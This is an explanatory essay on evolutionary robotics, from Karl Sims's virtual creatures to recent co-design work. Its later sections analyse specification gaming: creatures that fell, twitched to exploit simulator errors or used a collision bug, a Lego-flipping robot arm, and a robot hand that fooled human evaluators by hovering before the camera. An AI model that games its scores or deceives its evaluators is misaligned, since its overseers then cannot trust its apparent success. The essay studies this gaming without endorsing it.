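Researchers now usually divide the work into two linked searches, according to *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026). Bodies change from one generation to the next, and each new body gets time to learn how to move. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that genetic algorithms are still good at finding bodies, but that evolved controllers usually do worse than those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error using rewards. It adds that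 a mutation can change a robot's sensors and motors so that its old controller no longer fits. Sims's creatures had less of this problem because a new limb came with its own circuit.

A new body can still be a poor match for the rest of the old brain. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, measured how much this matters. They trained controllers for all 1,305,840 usable bodies of flat, soft robots that fit in a three-by-three grid of cells. They tested 20 controllers per generation for 300 generations for each body, nearly eight billion tests in all. This told them roughly how well each body could perform, so they could check what evolution missed when it changed body and controller together.

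All three evolutionary methods tested, including one designed to protect newly changed bodies, sometimes got stuck on a body one mutation away from a better one. The better body scored badly at first because its controller had not yet adapted to it, so selection removed it. Early scores were almost useless for ranking the best bodies, since some learn quickly and others need long training to perform well. Sims also selected creatures on their immediate scores, which may partly explain why his populations converged.

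Mertan and Cheney also found an advantage in evolving body and controller together. Some of the evolved controllers outperformed any they could train from scratch for the same body. They attribute this to the controllers' ancestors having worked in other bodies, which may have helped the search avoid dead ends.

In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) describe robots built from modules that can each roll and jump alone. Each module is a pair of rods joined by a motorised sphere, with its own battery and computer. Five modules can be joined in about a hundred billion ways. The researchers compressed each possible design into eight numbers, searched the resulting space for good designs and trained a controller for each candidate by reinforcement learning. They built three of the designs, with three, four and five modules.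 The controllers were trained on flat simulated ground, yet the robots moved over grass, gravel, sand and mud without further training. During training, the team had varied the simulated weights, friction and other properties so that the controllers could not depend on one exact set of conditions.

Sam Kriegman, who led the work, calls them "the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer" in Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026). The announcement describes a search by mutation and selection. The 2025 preprint instead describes Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to estimate which designs are likely to be good and tests those next. The method may have changed before publication, but the one in the preprint is less like Sims's than the word "evolving" suggests.

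In *Transformer Transformer*, Ha, Liu and Song replace breeding with a model that takes a demonstrated movement and generates a complete robot to perform it, including the joints, motors and weights. They built one of these designs, for flinging out cloth, and it followed the intended movement with 73% less error than the original robot. In simulation, the model worked better and faster than an evolutionary method they tested against it.

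### Intelligence that nobody designed

Mordvintsev, the DeepDream engineer, told Bauman that if he had seen Sims's creatures in the mid-1990s, he would have expected agile robots soon. He said this was "only starting to be realized and on completely different principles". He also described a wider problem in artificial life, that simulations usually stop becoming more complex at some point, however long they run. Sims replied that limited computing power had once been a plausible explanation but was becoming less plausible. He now focused on the genetic language, which has to be open-ended enough for new things to keep evolving.

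In 1994 Sims hoped for much more than agile robots. He expected that a control system capable of intelligent behaviour might be "a complex mess beyond our understanding", which people would struggle to design. Evolution doesn't need a designer who understands the result, so he thought it might offer a practical route to intelligence. His evidence was a set of creatures that could swim, walk, follow a light or fight over a cube, which is a long way from intelligence. Today's large neural networks support part of his idea, because their workings are hard to understand and nobody designed them in detail, though they mostly come from training on data rather than evolution. Sims told Bauman that both approaches can produce complexity that people would have great trouble designing by hand.

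In the same interview, published in November 2025, he said he did not think artificial general intelligence was around the corner. He also thought much current AI "doesn't necessarily 'invent' new things very well", because it relies on existing data. Evolution builds on random variations that work, so in theory it can produce something no one would have predicted. He said current AI might somehow incorporate this process, but he thought it typically didn't.

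A mathematical result from 2026 is strong evidence against his view of invention. The Decoder reported in May, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model had learned from existing data, but it could not have copied the answer, because mathematicians had not found one in 80 years of looking.

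## How did the creatures cheat, and what does that show about AI?

Before Sims evolved the walkers, swimmers and jumpers he published, some of his runs produced creatures that scored well without walking, swimming or jumping. He described these failures in a few sentences in 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues including Sims, gave most of the detail. It collects 32 anecdotes from people who work on digital evolution.

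### Falling instead of walking

Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over the ground during a ten-second test. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

Some simple geometry shows why this paid. An upright pole of height h has its centre of mass at h/2. If its foot stays in place as it falls, the centre of mass ends up h/2 to one side, so the average speed over ten seconds is

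(h/2) / 10 = h/20

A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, and it needs no muscles or brain. A mutation that lengthens a block is also much more likely than a series of mutations that produces a working leg.

Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before its test. He switched off its muscles and the ground's friction, ran the simulation until its centre of mass settled at a stable low point, and only then began scoring. Without friction, level ground can push a creature up but not sideways, so the collapse couldn't give it a running start.

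Falling was also a problem in the contest over the cube, because a tall enough creature could topple onto it. Sims again let the bodies relax first. He also started each creature behind an imaginary plane that sloped up and away from the cube, placing it so that it touched both the plane and the ground. Taller creatures therefore had to start further back. Sims doesn't give the slope, but if it was 45 degrees, a pole of height h would stand a distance h behind the bottom edge of the plane. If the pole fell forward, its tip would land on that edge, short of the cube. With a steeper plane, the tip would land beyond the edge.

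Neither repair rules out falling altogether. A creature that stands steadily on a broad base can still tip itself over with its muscles, and Sims reports that some contestants in the finished system reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward. He lists this among the methods that evolved but calls simply falling onto the cube "inelegant", so his taste partly determined what counted as cheating.

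### Energy from nowhere

Some swimmers took advantage of errors in the simulated physics. Sims first used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step. This is accurate enough when they change little within a step, but errors build up if a part keeps reversing direction. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures quickly twitched small parts of their bodies, gained energy from these errors and travelled through the water at unrealistic speeds.

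A weight on a frictionless spring shows how such errors grow. Its energy should never change, but each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωt)²

where t is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. If ωt is 0.01, the weight gains a hundredth of one per cent per step. If it swings ten times as fast, it gains 1% per step, and its energy doubles in 70 steps. The creatures were more complicated than this, but it shows why a fast twitch could gain so much more than a slow stroke. Sims's rule for muscles probably helped too. A muscle's maximum strength depended on the larger of the two blocks it joined, so a big block could shake a tiny one very fast.

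The error-checking steps of Sims's finished simulator were presumably the repair, though Lehman and colleagues don't describe it.

Some jumpers depended on a different error, a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. A real body can't lift itself by hitting itself, because the two parts push each other equally hard in opposite directions. The score didn't rule out these jumps, because it measured the height of the creature's lowest part, and in the simulated world the whole creature had left the ground. Sims corrected the bug, but the published accounts don't explain what was wrong with the code.

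### Wrong score or wrong physics

A tall pole would also fall over in the real world, so the simulated physics was right. The falling creatures are a case of specification gaming because the score rewarded something Sims didn't want. The creatures would still have fallen in a more accurate simulator, so Sims had to change the conditions under which they earned their score.

The twitching swimmers and the corner-knocking jumpers exploited errors in the simulator, and neither trick would have worked in a physical machine. Speed and height were reasonable to reward, and almost any other score for swimming or jumping would have rewarded the same exploits, so Sims had to correct the simulated physics. He could tell what to fix by watching the creatures, but a program given only the scores could not have distinguished a good swimmer from a twitching one.

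Later researchers ran into both problems in their own simulators. In work published in 2008, Peter Krčah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. When the test began, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

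Sims's measure for jumping would have prevented both tricks because it used the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment. The tower's lowest part never leaves the ground, and by the time the toppling creature's foot is high in the air, its head has become the lowest part. Krčah's second score differs from Sims's only in that it keeps tracking the block that was lowest at the start, and this difference let somersaulting score higher than jumping.

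The vibrating soft robots exploited a flaw in their simulator. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, bred robots from small soft cubes, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle. They scored each robot on how far its centre of mass moved in ten cycles. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes, which were assumed to be more stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots evolved bodies of only a few cubes, making the time steps so long that the lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum robot size, added damping where a robot touched the ground and changed how the program chose its time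 steps.

Here the shape of the body determined how accurate the physics was. Sims's later simulator also varied its time steps, but it based them on estimated error, so having fewer blocks would not by itself have made a creature's physics less accurate.

Correcting the physics can take more than one attempt. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

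Krčah and Cheney had similar difficulties with other simulators, so Sims's probably didn't come from a quirk in his code. The anecdotes Lehman and colleagues collected can't show how often such things happen, because they asked for them on mailing lists and chose the best of 90 submissions, leaving out experiments in which nothing strange happened.

### How good is the evidence about Sims?

In 1994 Sims wrote that creatures could reach high speeds by falling over, and that it can be necessary to prevent this. He warned that any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He thought this could be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. He didn't mention twitching or creatures that knocked their corners together.

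The 2018 account supplies both, and Sims co-wrote it. It links to a video of a falling creature, so it doesn't rest on memory alone. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for his film of the project, also points to "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a reel of outtakes showing unexpected cheating. None of these sources gives the number of runs that went wrong, how tall the creatures grew or how fast the twitching ones swam. Lehman and colleagues partly blame scientific custom for such gaps. Researchers usually report only their final, successful experiments, and they seldom include a surprise that gets in the way of the research question.

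An earlier, less reliable retelling appears in *The Power of Simulation* (1999), where the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes creatures that grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, because of a bug in how the simulation conserved momentum. She supports this with Sims's general warning about bugs, which mentions neither paddles nor momentum. The story may still be true, and she may have taken it from film footage. It may also be another version of the corner-knocking bug, although her creatures travel along and those in the 2018 account fly upward.

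Hayles also writes that exceptionally tall creatures evolved in the contest and won by falling on the cube. Sims wrote only that his starting zones helped to prevent this, so the papers don't show that it happened in a contest. Hayles correctly reports that taller creatures had to start further back, but later says that Sims "put a limit on how tall the creatures can get". The papers describe no such limit. Sims capped the number of blocks, but a creature with few blocks can still be tall.

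### How the creatures entered writing on AI safety

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, combined several collections into one master list, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She wanted behaviours that were clearly hacks and not just poor solutions, and she included evolutionary algorithms that gamed their fitness functions. Sims has three entries in an April 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, called "falling", "twitching" and "clapping". The "clapping" entry describes the corner-knocking bug but omits that the creatures were supposed to jump.

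All three entries give Sims's 1994 paper as the original source and credit the 2018 collection. The 1994 paper includes the remark about falling and the warning about bugs, but it doesn't mention twitching or clapping. The entries therefore date the experiments correctly but mislead readers about when those two behaviors were reported.

The story got shorter as it spread. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce fast creatures but "merely spawned very tall creatures" that fell over. It omits the fix, after which the same method produced creatures that crawled, hopped and walked.

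*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, doesn't mention Sims, though they had collected around 60 cases by then. Its example of a simulator bug is a walking robot from 2019 that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish wrong scores from software bugs, and they point to the wrong scores when they discuss AI safety. Krakovna and colleagues instead treat the training environment as part of the task's specification, so they count a simulator exploit as a kind of specification gaming. Their broader category makes sense for judging whether a system did what its designer intended, but the narrower terms are more useful to someone repairing the system, because they indicate whether to change the score or the physics.

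### Blind selection and trained models

The creatures' cheating may have no bearing on current AI. Sims's creatures arose from random mutation and selection, and nothing in their small brains represented the score or what he wanted, so it was cheating only from an observer's point of view. A language model learns from human writing and receives its instructions in words, so it has far more information about what people mean. Two of the three tricks on Krakovna's list also depended on errors in the simulated physics, which the real world doesn't have.

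The usual reply is that mutation and training both optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Both processes favour whatever raises the measurement, and neither needs an intention to cheat. Some cases from reinforcement learning, which doesn't use breeding, support this. In 2017 Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. Krčah's creatures did almost exactly the same with their lowest block. Krakovna's list also includes a 2018 experiment by David Ha, in which a reinforcement learning agent that could alter its own body developed extremely long legs and fell forward to reach the goal.

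Krakovna and colleagues see faulty physics in a simulator as one example of a broader problem, which is a false assumption about the world in which the system operates. Someone who designs a system to direct traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. A capable enough system could find one and use it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in a specification can matter more as AI improves.

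I have no such ready answer to the point about information. The robot cases don't provide one, because those robots had no more information about what their designers wanted than Sims's creatures did.

Having a person do the scoring prevents some cheating, but not all of it. Anyone who bred walkers by eye, as Sims bred his pictures, would have rejected the falling poles at once. But when Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand on human judgements in 2017, it learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the human evaluators rewarded it for appearing to grasp the object.
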